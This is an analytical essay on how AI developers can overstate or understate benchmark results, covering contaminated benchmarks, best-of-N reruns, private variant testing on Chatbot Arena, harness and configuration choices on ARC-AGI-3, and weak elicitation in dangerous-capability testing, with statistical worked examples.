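OpenAI also used one model to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about the benchmark. All three could reproduce details of some problems or their official solutions. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and asked other developers to do the same.

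The Decoder, a technology news site, suggested that OpenAI might have had a strategic motive, since a contaminated benchmark can inflate rivals' scores. OpenAI's motive is unknown, but its reasons can be judged separately. They would apply whichever company was ahead, and some of the evidence counted against its own model. Later scores also support its case. The audit implies that about 82 of the 500 problems were close to impossible for a model that had not seen the hidden requirements. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports a top score of 97% on one public leaderboard by September, which leaves at most 15 problems unsolved. That model must therefore have passed at least 67 of the 82, either by memorising details or by guessing the requirements unusually well.

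However, OpenAI audited problems that o3 tended to fail, which helped it find tests that were too strict but would have missed most tests that were too lenient. The coding company that read only its own model's logs made the same kind of mistake. OpenAI also didn't estimate how many points memorisation had added to any model's score.

In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that about 30% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, its recommended replacement, were broken. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation, which it had made five months earlier. This time, the reviewers also looked for tests that let incomplete fixes pass. As Ganhotra notes, OpenAI did not release its verdicts on individual tasks from either review, so others cannot recalculate scores using only the sound tasks.

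The retirement of SWE-bench Verified was probably justified, but companies could give similar reasons for dropping many other benchmarks. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) found major faults in 137 of 500 sampled questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which developers still report. A company could cite those faults to drop the benchmark after a bad score, or keep reporting it after a good one. Even a good reason for dropping a benchmark therefore doesn't show whether the company's score prompted the decision.

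### A fixed core list

One remedy is a short list of benchmarks that every developer must report. If someone had chosen the six benchmarks in the worked example beforehand, the expected lead would have been zero. The list would also have to specify the metric, the subset and the rivals, or developers would select the ones that favored them. Whoever maintains the list would also decide when to retire a benchmark, and would retire it for every developer at once.

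The main drawback is that developers would train for the list. SWE-bench Verified had become a standard part of launch announcements, and its coding problems came from public code that many developers use for training. Bean and colleagues warn that even without leaked answers, repeated efforts to improve on a popular benchmark favour techniques that suit that benchmark. The small gap between reported and unreported benchmarks in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* suggests that this effect was modest up to 2025, though a comparison of nine benchmarks with ten could easily miss a larger effect.

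An official list could also keep a bad benchmark in use. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, explains that it added the benchmark to its public dashboard when developers began moving to it, and that it tested all the models under one setup. This prevented one kind of unfair comparison but could not fix the benchmark's faulty tasks. A list revised once a year might have required everyone to keep reporting SWE-bench Pro scores for months after the faults became known.

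A short list also discards information. When Lin and Lin tried to predict how models would rank on held-out benchmarks, the average rank correlation fell from 0.84 using all the available benchmarks to 0.80 using a curated ten. That loss is fairly small, and developers could still publish other scores beside the core ones.

### A duty to explain omissions

Under the other remedy, developers can choose which benchmarks to publish but must explain what they leave out. Bean and colleagues suggest something similar for benchmark creators, who would publish a checklist and explain each item they skipped.

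A duty of this kind must specify which benchmarks it covers. If it covered all 26 coding benchmarks in the *SLR-Eval* survey, developers would have to write about 20 explanations per release for coding alone, and most would be boilerplate. A more workable rule would cover the core list and every benchmark in the developer's previous release. Outsiders could check both lists, and developers could no longer drop a benchmark from one model to the next without explanation.

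A developer can easily find a reason to leave out a benchmark, as the faults in Humanity's Last Exam show. The statement would be much more useful if the developer also had to say whether it had run the benchmark and, if so, give the score. Withholding a result works in Dye's model because readers don't know whether the result exists. A developer that had to write "not run" or "run, score withheld" could no longer exploit that uncertainty without making a false statement, which would be fraud. Developers can also publish a doubtful score with a warning, as OpenAI did in April 2026 when it added a note about evidence of memorisation to GPT-5.5's SWE-bench Pro result.

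I expect the two remedies to work better together, since the core list limits the choice of benchmarks and the statement covers changes outside the list. Even with both, a developer could run a core benchmark ten times and then decide which score to report.

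## Unreported reruns and publishing the best score

Best-of-N reporting means running an evaluation N times, or testing N variants of a model, and publishing only the best score. The published score is genuine, but readers would be wrong to take it as typical.

### Why the same model gets different scores

A language model writes one token at a time and chooses each token partly at random, unless the evaluator sets the temperature to zero. At temperature zero, the model should always choose the most likely token, so every run should be identical.

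In practice, scores still differ between identical runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three open-weight coding models on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified. They used two harnesses and two temperature settings, and ran each of the twelve configurations ten times. The standard deviation across ten identical runs was between 0.7 and 1.8 points, typically about 1.5, and the best run beat the worst by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the spread.

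At that setting, much of the variation comes from rounding errors, which depend on the hardware and on how the server groups requests. A tiny error can change which of two nearly equally likely tokens the model picks. Bjarnason and colleagues found that runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. If a coding agent opens a different file at the start, it may end up with a completely different fix.

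A model's score varies between runs only because of tasks that it sometimes passes and sometimes fails. In *AgentLens* (2026), GLM-5.1 was run five times under identical conditions on 32 test cases. It passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. Much of this variation cancels out in the total score. If a model has an even chance of solving each of 100 problems in a set of 500, and always gets the same result on the other 400, the standard deviation of its score is √(100 × 0.25) = 5 problems, or one percentage point.

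### What keeping the best run adds

Publishing the higher of two runs overstates a model's true average score by about 0.56σ on average, if repeated runs of one configuration give independent scores that are normally distributed around the true average with standard deviation σ. The higher score equals the average of the two plus half the gap between them. The average of the two has no bias, so the bias of the higher score is half the expected gap. The difference between the two scores has standard deviation √2 × σ, and the expected absolute value of a normal variable centred on zero is √(2/π) times its standard deviation. The bias is therefore half of √2 × √(2/π) × σ, which equals σ/√π.

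For N runs, let F(x) be the chance that one run scores below x. The chance that all N runs score below x is F(x)^N, and the expected gain from keeping the best is

∫ (F(x) − F(x)^N) dx

F(x)^N is smaller than F(x) wherever F(x) is between 0 and 1, so the gain from publishing the best score is positive for any noise distribution. If the noise is normally distributed, the gain rises quickly over the first few runs and slowly after that.

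| Runs | Expected gain | Points if σ = 0.7 | Points if σ = 1.5 | Points if σ = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56σ | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1.16σ | 0.8 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 1.1 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| 27 | 2.0σ | 1.4 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 2.5σ | 1.8 | 3.8 | 4.5 |

These gains are large compared with the improvements that put a model at the top of a leaderboard. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) found that the top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points. A developer could expect to gain that much by reporting the best of five runs of an unchanged model, even with the least noisy of the twelve configurations.

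The ten-run experiment allows a rough check of the formula. One configuration of the model Qwen3-32B averaged 23.9% with a standard deviation of 1.4 points. The formula predicts that the best of ten runs would be about 2.2 points above average, and the actual gain was 2.5. For a configuration of another model, DeepSWE-preview, the formula predicts 1.5 points and the actual gain was 1.0.

The formula can also overstate the gain. *cua-speedrun* (2026) includes five runs of GPT-6 Astra on 50 computer-use tasks. The average score was 90.82% with a standard deviation of 1.79, so the formula would give a gain of about 2 points from keeping the best run. But taking the best result on each task across all five runs gives only 91.62%, so the best run cannot have beaten the average by more than 0.8 points. The model nearly always got the same result and occasionally did worse, so picking the best run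 could add little.

A developer can also select runs and then average them. If the developer in the STREAM example, which made forty runs and averaged ten, had chosen the ten best, the published average would be about 1.9 points too high with σ = 1.5. Those ten runs would also vary less than ten chosen at random, so a confidence interval calculated from their spread would be only about half as wide as it should be. The report would look more careful than one based on a single run, even though its score would be more inflated than if the developer had published the better of two runs.

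Running a test many times is not suspicious in itself. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a calculation from the SWE-bench experiment that a developer needs about nine runs to detect a real gain of 2 points and about 36 to detect a gain of 1 point. A developer that reports the average of all 36 runs gives readers a more reliable score than one that runs the test once.

### Different variants and several attempts

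Choosing among variants of a model differs from choosing among reruns because the variants may have different true average scores. Suppose these averages have standard deviation τ and each measured score also contains noise with standard deviation σ. The measured scores then have standard deviation √(τ² + σ²), and the top-scoring variant's expected lead over the average variant grows with N as in the table. On average, a share τ²/(τ² + σ²) of that lead is real and the rest is luck.

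Suppose a developer tests ten variants and measurement noise has a standard deviation (σ) of 1.5 points. If all the variants are equally good, the winner is expected to score 2.3 points above the average variant, all of it luck. If the variants' true scores also have a standard deviation (τ) of 1.5, the expected lead is 3.3 points, half of it luck. If τ is 3, the expected lead is 5.2 points, of which 1.0 is luck. The more the variants differ in quality, the less the winner's score overstates how good it is. Testing several variants and releasing the best is ordinary product development, and customers benefit from it. The overstatement arises when the developer publishes the same measurement it used to pick the winner.

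A developer can also give the model several attempts at each problem and disclose this. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Bjarnason and colleagues found that DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of problems on a single attempt, 52.9% on at least one of five attempts, and only 15.5% on all five. Publishing the best of five complete runs would have given only about 36%, because good and bad luck on individual problems mostly cancel out over a complete run.

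*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that success on one attempt, success with retries and success every time measure different things. A programmer with automatic tests can discard four bad answers and keep the good one, so the 52.9% is useful to them. For someone who cannot check the answers, the 34.4% for a single attempt is more useful, or the 15.5% for success every time if any failure would be serious. Reporting any of these figures is not gaming if the report labels it, but a table that compares one model's pass@5 with a rival's single-attempt score would mislead readers. The choice matters less for more consistent models. GPT-6 Astra's score on the computer-use test rose only from 87.2% with one attempt to 88.0% with five.

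### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented dispute about best-of-N reporting concerns Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that opened in 2023 and is now called Arena. Visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the answer they prefer. A statistical method, the Bradley-Terry model, turns these votes, or "battles", into scores, and the gap between two scores predicts how often one model beats the other. On the usual scale, a model with a 100-point lead is expected to win about 64% of the time, and one with a 10-point lead about 51%.

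In April 2025, Singh, Nan and colleagues published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, an audit covering 2 million battles, 243 models and 42 providers from January 2024 to April 2025. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclosed that they had submitted models of their own. Their main complaint was that some providers could test many unreleased models privately, see the scores and publish only the best one.

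The leaderboard's published data left out these private tests. To find them, Singh and colleagues wrote a script that visited the site from January to March 2025, collected 5,864 battles and asked the unnamed models who they were. They attributed 27 private models on the main leaderboard to Meta, all seen in the month before it released Llama 4. Google had ten and Amazon seven. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that can read images. According to the conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the provider with 27 variants then made one model public, in second place. (The Llama 4 Maverick on the leaderboard was also a version customised to please voters, as the operators said in a statement that Willison (2025) reposted.)

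Models' answers about who made them are weak evidence, because models sometimes copy the answers of other companies' models. But most of the 27 gave the same answer many times, and Arena did not dispute the number in its reply. The bigger gap in the evidence is that nobody outside Meta and Arena saw the private scores, so the audit shows that Meta had the opportunity to pick the best of 27 but not how much it gained.

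Singh and colleagues ran two simulations to estimate the possible gain. In the first, they simulated a family of variants with an average score of 1200 and plotted the highest score a provider would find as it tested more of them. They report a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in their summary, but about 50 points for 20 variants in the main text. These figures can't both describe the same simulation, because testing more variants should give a larger gain. The second simulation showed that a provider with weaker models could overtake a stronger rival if it alone could test several variants and choose the best.

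They also ran a live experiment. In March 2025, they submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling the operators that the copies were identical. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both serious candidates for release. These scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

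### Arena's reply

Arena answered these claims one by one. Its strongest objection was to the simulated 100-point gain. It said the plot showed the maximum of a growing number of random draws from a distribution with a mean of 1200 and a variance that the researchers had chosen arbitrarily, without basing it on the leaderboard's data. A larger variance would have produced a larger gain.

A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, added that the simulation mixed two effects: true differences in quality between variants of a model, and luck in each score. Finding the best variant is part of a benchmark's purpose. The harm comes from the luck, which shrinks as votes accumulate. Arena ran its own simulation with identical variants, starting from real votes, and found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It expected even this gain to fade as new votes came in.

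Arena gave the live experiment's two scores as 1069 and 1054 and pointed out that their confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was within statistical noise. Arena also complained that the researchers had left the intervals out. The paper now gives them as roughly 20 points either side of each score.

Arena also rejected the charge of favouritism. It said that any provider could test as many variants as the system had room for, and that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. According to Arena, large companies submitted more models because they developed more, and Cohere itself had tested nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI.

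### Which claims survive

The 100-point gain is not a credible estimate of how far a score could be inflated. Arena's estimate of 11 points is much more plausible, and a rough calculation supports it. When a model wins about half its battles, a score based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of about 6 points. The best of 50 identical variants would score about 2.25 standard errors, or 14 points, too high. For 27 variants, the same method gives 13 points, and scaling down Arena's figure gives 10.

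The lower figure in the paper, 50 points for 20 variants, would require the measured scores to have a standard deviation of about 27 points. If noise has a standard deviation of only 6 points, nearly all the spread comes from real differences between variants, and just 2 or 3 of the winner's 50 points come from luck. Arena was therefore right that the simulation did not measure selection bias. A provider could gain 50 points by testing a varied set of candidates, but voters would still prefer the winner after its release.

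Arena is right that the 17-point difference between identical copies was noise, but the experiment still shows how a provider can benefit from noise by keeping the better of two scores. The benefit is smaller than the ranking gap suggests. With intervals of about 20 points either side, each score has a standard error of about 11 points, so the better of two identical copies would be about 6 points too high on average. The pair in the experiment happened to differ by rather more than expected. With fewer votes behind each score than in Arena's simulation, the best of 27 identical copies would be about 22 points too high.

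The two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B were 38 points apart, a little over twice the standard error of the difference. Voters probably did like one more than the other, so this result is better evidence of the value of having several candidates than of false scores.

The finding that private testing was unequal also holds up. Arena's explanation that big companies develop more models may account for much of the inequality, but its claim that everybody knew the rules is less convincing. In the same reply, Arena promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that all providers could test multiple variants, which suggests that the existing policy did not. When Singh and colleagues presented the work at NeurIPS later in 2025, they kept the finding on private testing, the simulation with two providers and the live experiment in their slides, but left out the 100-point figure.

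Some of the dispute over data came from different definitions of "open". Singh and colleagues estimated that fully open-source models, whose makers release more than the weights, had received 8.9% of the data. Arena objected that the true share for open models was 40.9%. But Singh and colleagues had counted open-weight models separately, at 29.7%, for a total of 38.6%.

Arena's defence of choosing the best variant has a further weakness that the bias calculation doesn't account for, which is that a model can become better at pleasing Arena's voters without becoming better at much else. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a model with different amounts of Arena data. For the version with the most data, the win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 Arena prompts with an AI judge, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while the score on the general knowledge test MMLU fell from 66.5% to 65.9%.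 Arena fairly objected that ArenaHard is not the live leaderboard. Still, a provider that picks from 27 candidates by Arena score may gain mostly in what Arena measures, and a rival with one candidate can't make that selection.

### From "provisional" to "preliminary"

Singh and colleagues wanted the leaderboard to publish every private score permanently and to cap the number of variants a provider could test at once, for example at three. LMArena did neither. Under its *Leaderboard Policy* (27 May 2025), if a provider tested more than 10 variants in parallel, LMArena would mark its score "provisional" until the public model received 2,000 fresh votes.

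The threshold was generous because a provider that tested exactly ten variants got no mark, and testing ten is enough for about two thirds of the gain from testing 50. A provider could also avoid the mark by testing ten variants and then ten more later, since the rule counted only variants tested in parallel.

Arena has since changed the rule. On 18 September 2025 it introduced a "preliminary" tag for any model that a provider had tested anonymously before release, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. A single private test now triggers the tag, so the rule also covers models with fewer than eleven. But the tag comes off after "enough" fresh votes, and neither the April 2026 policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), nor the current one, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, specifies how many.

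Providers may still test several variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a variant before its test is complete. Once Arena begins testing a public model, however, the provider cannot stop the test, and Arena publishes the score. Readers who see the "preliminary" tag can tell that private testing took place, but not how many variants the provider tried.

### Why fresh data correct the bias

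The reader may not need to know how many variants the provider tested. Votes cast after the provider has chosen and released a variant play no part in the choice, so their average is an unbiased estimate of how the model does with Arena's current visitors, however many others it beat. This holds only if the provider leaves the model unchanged and cannot withdraw it and enter another whenever the new votes are unfavorable.

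The correction also depends on whether Arena keeps the old votes. Suppose a score is 11 points too high after 3,000 private votes. If Arena adds 2,000 fresh votes and averages all 5,000, the score will still be about 6.6 points too high. It would take 27,000 fresh votes to reduce the excess to about one point. If Arena drops the private votes, the bias disappears at once, but the score will be noisier for a while. The policy does not specify which Arena does. Arena has discarded old votes at least once, in July 2026, when it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards from votes cast on or after 1 July, but it gave no reason in the changelog.

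A gain selected from many attempts can vanish completely on new data. *Frame geometry, fascicle extrapolation and leaderboard overfitting in muscle ultrasound* (2026) describes an entry in a competition on measuring muscles in ultrasound images that used the best of about 20 corrections its makers had tried on the public part of the data. This improved the public score by 0.009, on a score of about 0.24, but made the score very slightly worse on data the competitors had not seen.

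Outsiders can rerun a released model on a static benchmark, but they have to use the same questions. Averaging many reruns removes the luck of a particular run, but not the luck of a variant that happens to suit those questions. A model that solves 75% of 500 problems has a standard error of about 1.9 points from the choice of problems. If a developer tests 27 equally good variants whose scores have a correlation of 0.7, because they mostly succeed and fail on the same problems, the highest-scoring variant will score about 2 points more than it would on new problems of the same kind. That advantage will remain whenever someone repeats the test.

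Even without hidden variants, the top score on a static leaderboard tends to be too high, because the model in first place usually got lucky. Xu and colleagues estimated this excess at 0.9 points for the two models that shared first place among 173 on SWE-bench Verified. To test their correction on 14 benchmarks, they repeatedly split the tasks in half, ranked the models on one half and rescored them on the other. The top model's score was off by 2.4 points on average before the correction and 0.7 after it, though luck has a larger effect on half the tasks than on the full benchmark. The correction uses only the models on the leaderboard, so it can't allow for variants that a developer tested but never submitted.

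Outsiders don't know how many variants a developer tried before publishing a score. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) therefore calculated how many it could have tried before its published lead stopped being convincing. The number depends on how similar the variants are, because near-copies offer few chances for a lucky score. In their examples, 27 related variants required the same allowance for luck as 5 to 19 independent ones.

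They then examined 394 leads between neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking of open-weight models. In 391 cases, the lead was too small to be statistically convincing even if the developer had tested only one model. In their simpler calculation, the top model's lead would remain convincing even if its developer had tested 13 to 17 hidden variants. At one plausible level of similarity between the variants, that number fell to eight when they allowed for uncertainty in their other estimates.

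Yang and Chen suggest that leaderboards ask developers how many candidates they tested, or confirm the winner's score on independent data. A developer can understate this number, and outsiders will struggle to prove it. Confirming the score on new questions does not rely on the developer's count, but someone has to write those questions and keep them from the developer until it has chosen a model.

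## Choosing the configuration that gives the wanted score

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small puzzle games in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on it with one harness and 70.3% with another. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported both scores, along with figures for models from Anthropic and Google.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
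|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Fable's 97.7% comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, a list that doesn't show which harness was used. Fable very probably got this score with the adapter, because Argon's score in the same list matches the one Argon got with the adapter.

ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, uses the standard harness to compare all providers' models. In this harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes for itself. The adapter uses features that a provider built for its own models. For OpenAI's models, it preserves hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations.

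Anthropic's model is 11 points ahead with the standard harness, and OpenAI's is about 2 points ahead with adapters. The 11-point lead is probably more informative, since all three models are close to the maximum with adapters. But a company could truthfully claim first place for either model by publishing only the column that favors it.

Readers can see the problem because ARC Prize published both of Astra's scores. In September, it had also published both scores for the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, both numbers came out on launch day. The opening summary of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* mentioned only the 99.9%.

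OpenAI had a reasonable case for the adapter. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described an experiment with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with retained reasoning and compaction switched on. Customers can switch on the same settings, so the standard score understates the performance they would get.

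ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* distinguishes between what the two harnesses measure. The standard harness compares models under equal conditions, while the adapter measures how well a model does with its maker's own tools. Either score is misleading if the reader mistakes it for the other measurement.

### How the options multiply

The harness is only one part of a configuration. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) lists about thirty choices that a researcher can adjust after seeing early results. Some are obvious, such as the model version and the prompt wording. Others seem routine, such as whether to retry a refused request or how to score a garbled answer.

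Even a short list of choices produces many configurations. The table below is for a hypothetical developer who has two to five options for each of seven choices. The last column gives the expected gain from picking the best option instead of a typical one, if the options' effects are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point.

| Choice | Options | Expected gain from the best (points) |
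|---|---|---|
| Model version | 2 | 0.6 |
| Prompt | 5 | 1.2 |
| Harness | 3 | 0.8 |
| Tools | 2 | 0.6 |
| Reasoning budget | 4 | 1.0 |
| Number of attempts | 3 | 0.8 |
| Grader | 2 | 0.6 |
| All seven | 1,440 combinations | 5.6 |

If the choices don't affect one another, the developer can gain those 5.6 points with 15 runs instead of 1,440. It starts from any configuration, changes one choice at a time and keeps whichever option scores best. Real choices do interact, and noise in the scores will sometimes lead the developer to the wrong option, so it would usually gain somewhat less.

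Reporting the best of fifteen runs of a single configuration would add about 2.6 points through luck, given the typical noise of 1.5 points measured on SWE-bench Verified. That gain disappears when someone repeats the test, but most of the gain from choosing a configuration remains, because the model does score higher with that prompt and harness. Rerunning the published configuration will confirm the score, so it is a poor check on this kind of selection.

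Whether the extra points mislead readers depends on the claim. A hospital that plans to copy the developer's setup wants to know how the model performs with it. But if the developer tunes its own model and runs an equally good rival with default settings, its model will appear to lead by 5.6 points. Even a table that listed both configurations in full would not tell readers that the developer had searched for better settings only for its own model.

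### One experiment with 2,430 versions

Vaccaro tested how far such choices can move the result of a single experiment on anchoring, a human bias in which a number people have just seen pulls their later estimates towards it. Vaccaro combined nine language models, three system prompts (background instructions to the model), three anchor distances, three ways of delivering the anchor, five estimation questions and two rules for handling outliers. This gave 2,430 specifications, each of them defensible.

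Each specification produced an anchoring index, on which zero means no effect and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The models' scores ranged from strongly negative, meaning their estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1.0. A researcher could have picked specifications to show that language models share the human bias, lack it, or have the opposite one.

The researcher could even have made the finding look robust. Vaccaro imagines a paper reporting that three models from different families all show the bias. Nine models provide 84 possible sets of three, and readers wouldn't know how many sets the researcher had looked at.

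The full range somewhat exaggerates the effect of the choices. If all 2,430 specifications had the same true index and differed only by random noise, the highest and lowest results would still be about seven standard deviations apart. Some of the variation also comes from real differences between models and between questions. Vaccaro offers the simulation as an illustration and takes no position on whether language models have the bias.

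Vaccaro also argues that ordinary benchmarks leave less room for this kind of search, because their tasks and scoring are standard. They do leave less, but GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show that a fixed benchmark can still leave a lot. ARC Prize ran the model at six levels of reasoning effort with each harness:

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Standard cost ($ thousands) | Adapter score | Adapter cost ($ thousands) |
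|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 49.8 | 96.7% | 23.5 |
| Low | 17.5% | 38.2 | 98.0% | 21.3 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 48.1 | 98.4% | 19.3 |
| High | 54.8% | 40.7 | 99.9% | 18.8 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 37.3 | 98.4% | 18.1 |
| Max | 62.7% | 26.1 | 98.6% | 17.3 |

Changing two settings moved the score from 17.5% to 99.9%, with the same model, games and scoring rule throughout. The pattern would also have been hard to predict, because with the standard harness Astra did twice as well with no reasoning effort as with low effort.

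### Llama 4 Maverick and the word "experimental"

Readers are less likely to question the model version than the harness, because they assume that the model in the table is the one that was released. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, its announcement gave a Chatbot Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick, enough for second place. People who downloaded Maverick got a different version, which appealed less to the leaderboard's voters. The leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made the difference clearer, and when they added the released version, it ranked around 32nd.

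In Meta's defence, it never claimed that the two versions were identical, and the word "experimental" appeared in both the announcement and the name of the leaderboard entry. A careful reader could have noticed the word and asked what it meant.

The "experimental" label was true but inadequate as disclosure, because most people would take it to mean unfinished and expect the finished version to do at least as well. They couldn't tell from it that Meta had tuned the ranked version for what the leaderboard measures. Under STREAM, developers should explain how the version they tested relates to the one they released. Meta could have done this in one sentence: "We tuned this version for conversation, and the one you can download has no Arena score yet."

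It is less clear whether Meta chose the version because of its score. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants, so Meta could have done so. If Meta had instead decided to enter a version tuned for voters before seeing any scores, it would not have reported selectively, but it would still have entered a tuned version under a vague label. In either case, the reader would be wrong about the downloadable model.

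### How often papers describe the configuration

Incomplete descriptions make configuration shopping easier to hide, and they cause confusion even when nobody has picked a configuration for its score. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* grew out of two reports that gave nominally the same model scores about ten points apart on SWE-bench Verified. After an afternoon of reading, the researchers still didn't know which score to cite. One report had used the benchmark's official harness and the other a custom one, and the official harness had also changed in the meantime.

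They then examined twelve papers that introduced well-known benchmarks, eight for agents and four older ones with static questions. They scored each paper from 0 to 1 on how well it identified the benchmark, the harness, the model's settings, the cost and the reasons for failures. The agent papers averaged 0.38 and the static ones 0.66. None of the agent papers disclosed what it cost to run the models. None fully specified its harness, mainly because they didn't state the exact software environment.

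One person did all the scoring in a single pass, and some of the marks look inconsistent. The paper for MBPP, a static coding benchmark, got full marks for cost because it reported the computing power and emissions of training. The SWE-bench paper also reported training compute but got zero because it left out the cost of running the models. If MBPP had got zero too, the average for static benchmarks would have dropped to 0.59.

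The researchers suggest that the harness field, which applies only to agents, lowered the agent average. But by their own marks, removing the field lowers the average slightly, to 0.36. So the gap between agent and static benchmarks is probably real, though smaller than the headline figures, and the comparison includes only four static papers. The audit covers papers that introduce benchmarks, which may differ from the reports companies publish at a launch.

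The researchers found no false statements in the twelve papers. Every score of zero was for an omission, so they recommend that harnesses write out the details automatically after each run. This would take little effort and would help honest evaluators a good deal. But a developer with fifteen automatic records could still publish only the one it preferred.

*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), a much larger study, searched 112,303 records and found 18,574 academic papers that test language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. Only 21.2% of the full texts on models with a reasoning mode stated whether it was on. In 52.5% of the abstracts, the conclusions were about "AI" in general rather than the models tested.

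The papers also tended to test weak models. Gringras and Salahshoor compared each model with the best one publicly available at the time, using a capability index from the research group Epoch AI on which GPT-5 scores 150. The median gap was 10.45 points, a third more than the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. But most papers don't say when the tests were run, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate the dates. In the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a score on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points. The estimated dates may have inflated the 10.45-point figure, or researchers who record dates may be quicker to test new models.

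Few of these researchers probably chose a weak model for its low score. Publication is slow, and older or smaller models are cheaper. But their papers can still mislead readers. Gringras and Salahshoor describe an imaginary study of GPT-4o mini, with reasoning off, no tools and no web search, which concludes that language models fail at clinical diagnosis. A newspaper then reports that AI fails at diagnosis, and a doctor believes the report. The configuration made the technology look less capable than it was, though no one involved wanted that result.

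### When a low score is the convenient one

A developer may well want a low score when it tests whether its model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. A high score can delay the model's release or require expensive safeguards, so the developer has a reason to prefer low-scoring configurations that it would not use to market the model.

Whoever runs an evaluation could get a low score through several small weaknesses in the setup, none of which would look like sabotage or even negligence to a reviewer. Gringras and Salahshoor calculate how such weaknesses compound. If nine aspects of the setup each preserve 95% of the model's performance, and their effects multiply, the test captures only 63% of what the model can do. At 90% each, it captures 39%. The multiplication is a simplification, because a good harness can partly make up for a poor prompt.

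At low reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness and 98.0% with the adapter. If ARC-AGI-3 measured a dangerous skill and the alarm threshold were 50%, a developer could stay under the threshold by publishing only the 17.5%, with every setting accurately described. STREAM's elicitation fields would help an expert notice that the developer had left out an obvious improvement, but most readers wouldn't know what a stronger setup would have scored.

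Weak elicitation can also be unintentional. When a model does badly on a coding benchmark, its developers suspect a fault and read the logs, like the evaluators in the earlier example who found that their harness was cutting off answers. On a weapons benchmark, developers hope for a low score, so they have less reason to look when they get one, and the same fault would go unfixed. A developer that stops improving its setup once the score is comfortably low has chosen that setup after seeing the results, even if everyone on the team believes the model is harmless.

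This argument from incentives doesn't show that any particular developer has weakened a test on purpose. Developers also have reasons to test thoroughly. They would be embarrassed if outsiders easily got dangerous help from a model they had called safe, and many of their safety staff took the job because they worry about models giving such help.

### What "no failures found" can establish

Some safety tests report a count instead of a score. Testers try many times to get harmful output from the model, and the developer reports that they never succeeded. The strength of that evidence depends partly on the number of attempts.

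If the model has a probability p of producing harmful output in each independent trial, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 1% and n = 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. Zero failures in 300 trials therefore rules out rates above about 1% at the 95% confidence level, but not lower rates. When there are no failures, dividing three by the number of trials gives approximately this upper limit.

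| Harm rate to rule out at 95% confidence | Trials needed, all without a failure |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

A model with a true harm rate of 0.1% has a 74% chance of giving no harmful answers in 300 trials. If users sent it a million similar requests, it would produce about a thousand harmful answers. That might be acceptable if the answers were insults, but even one answer with working instructions for making a pathogen could be too many.

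The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, but sets of test prompts often contain many variations of the same prompt. If 300 prompts came from 30 templates, and all the prompts from one template succeeded or failed together, there would be only 30 independent trials, and the upper limit would be 9.5% instead of 1%.

Unreported repeats are just as damaging here as on a leaderboard. A model with a harm rate of 1% rarely completes 300 trials without a failure. But if a developer ran the whole test twenty times with new prompts, it would have a 63% chance of getting at least one run with no failures, and could publish only that run.

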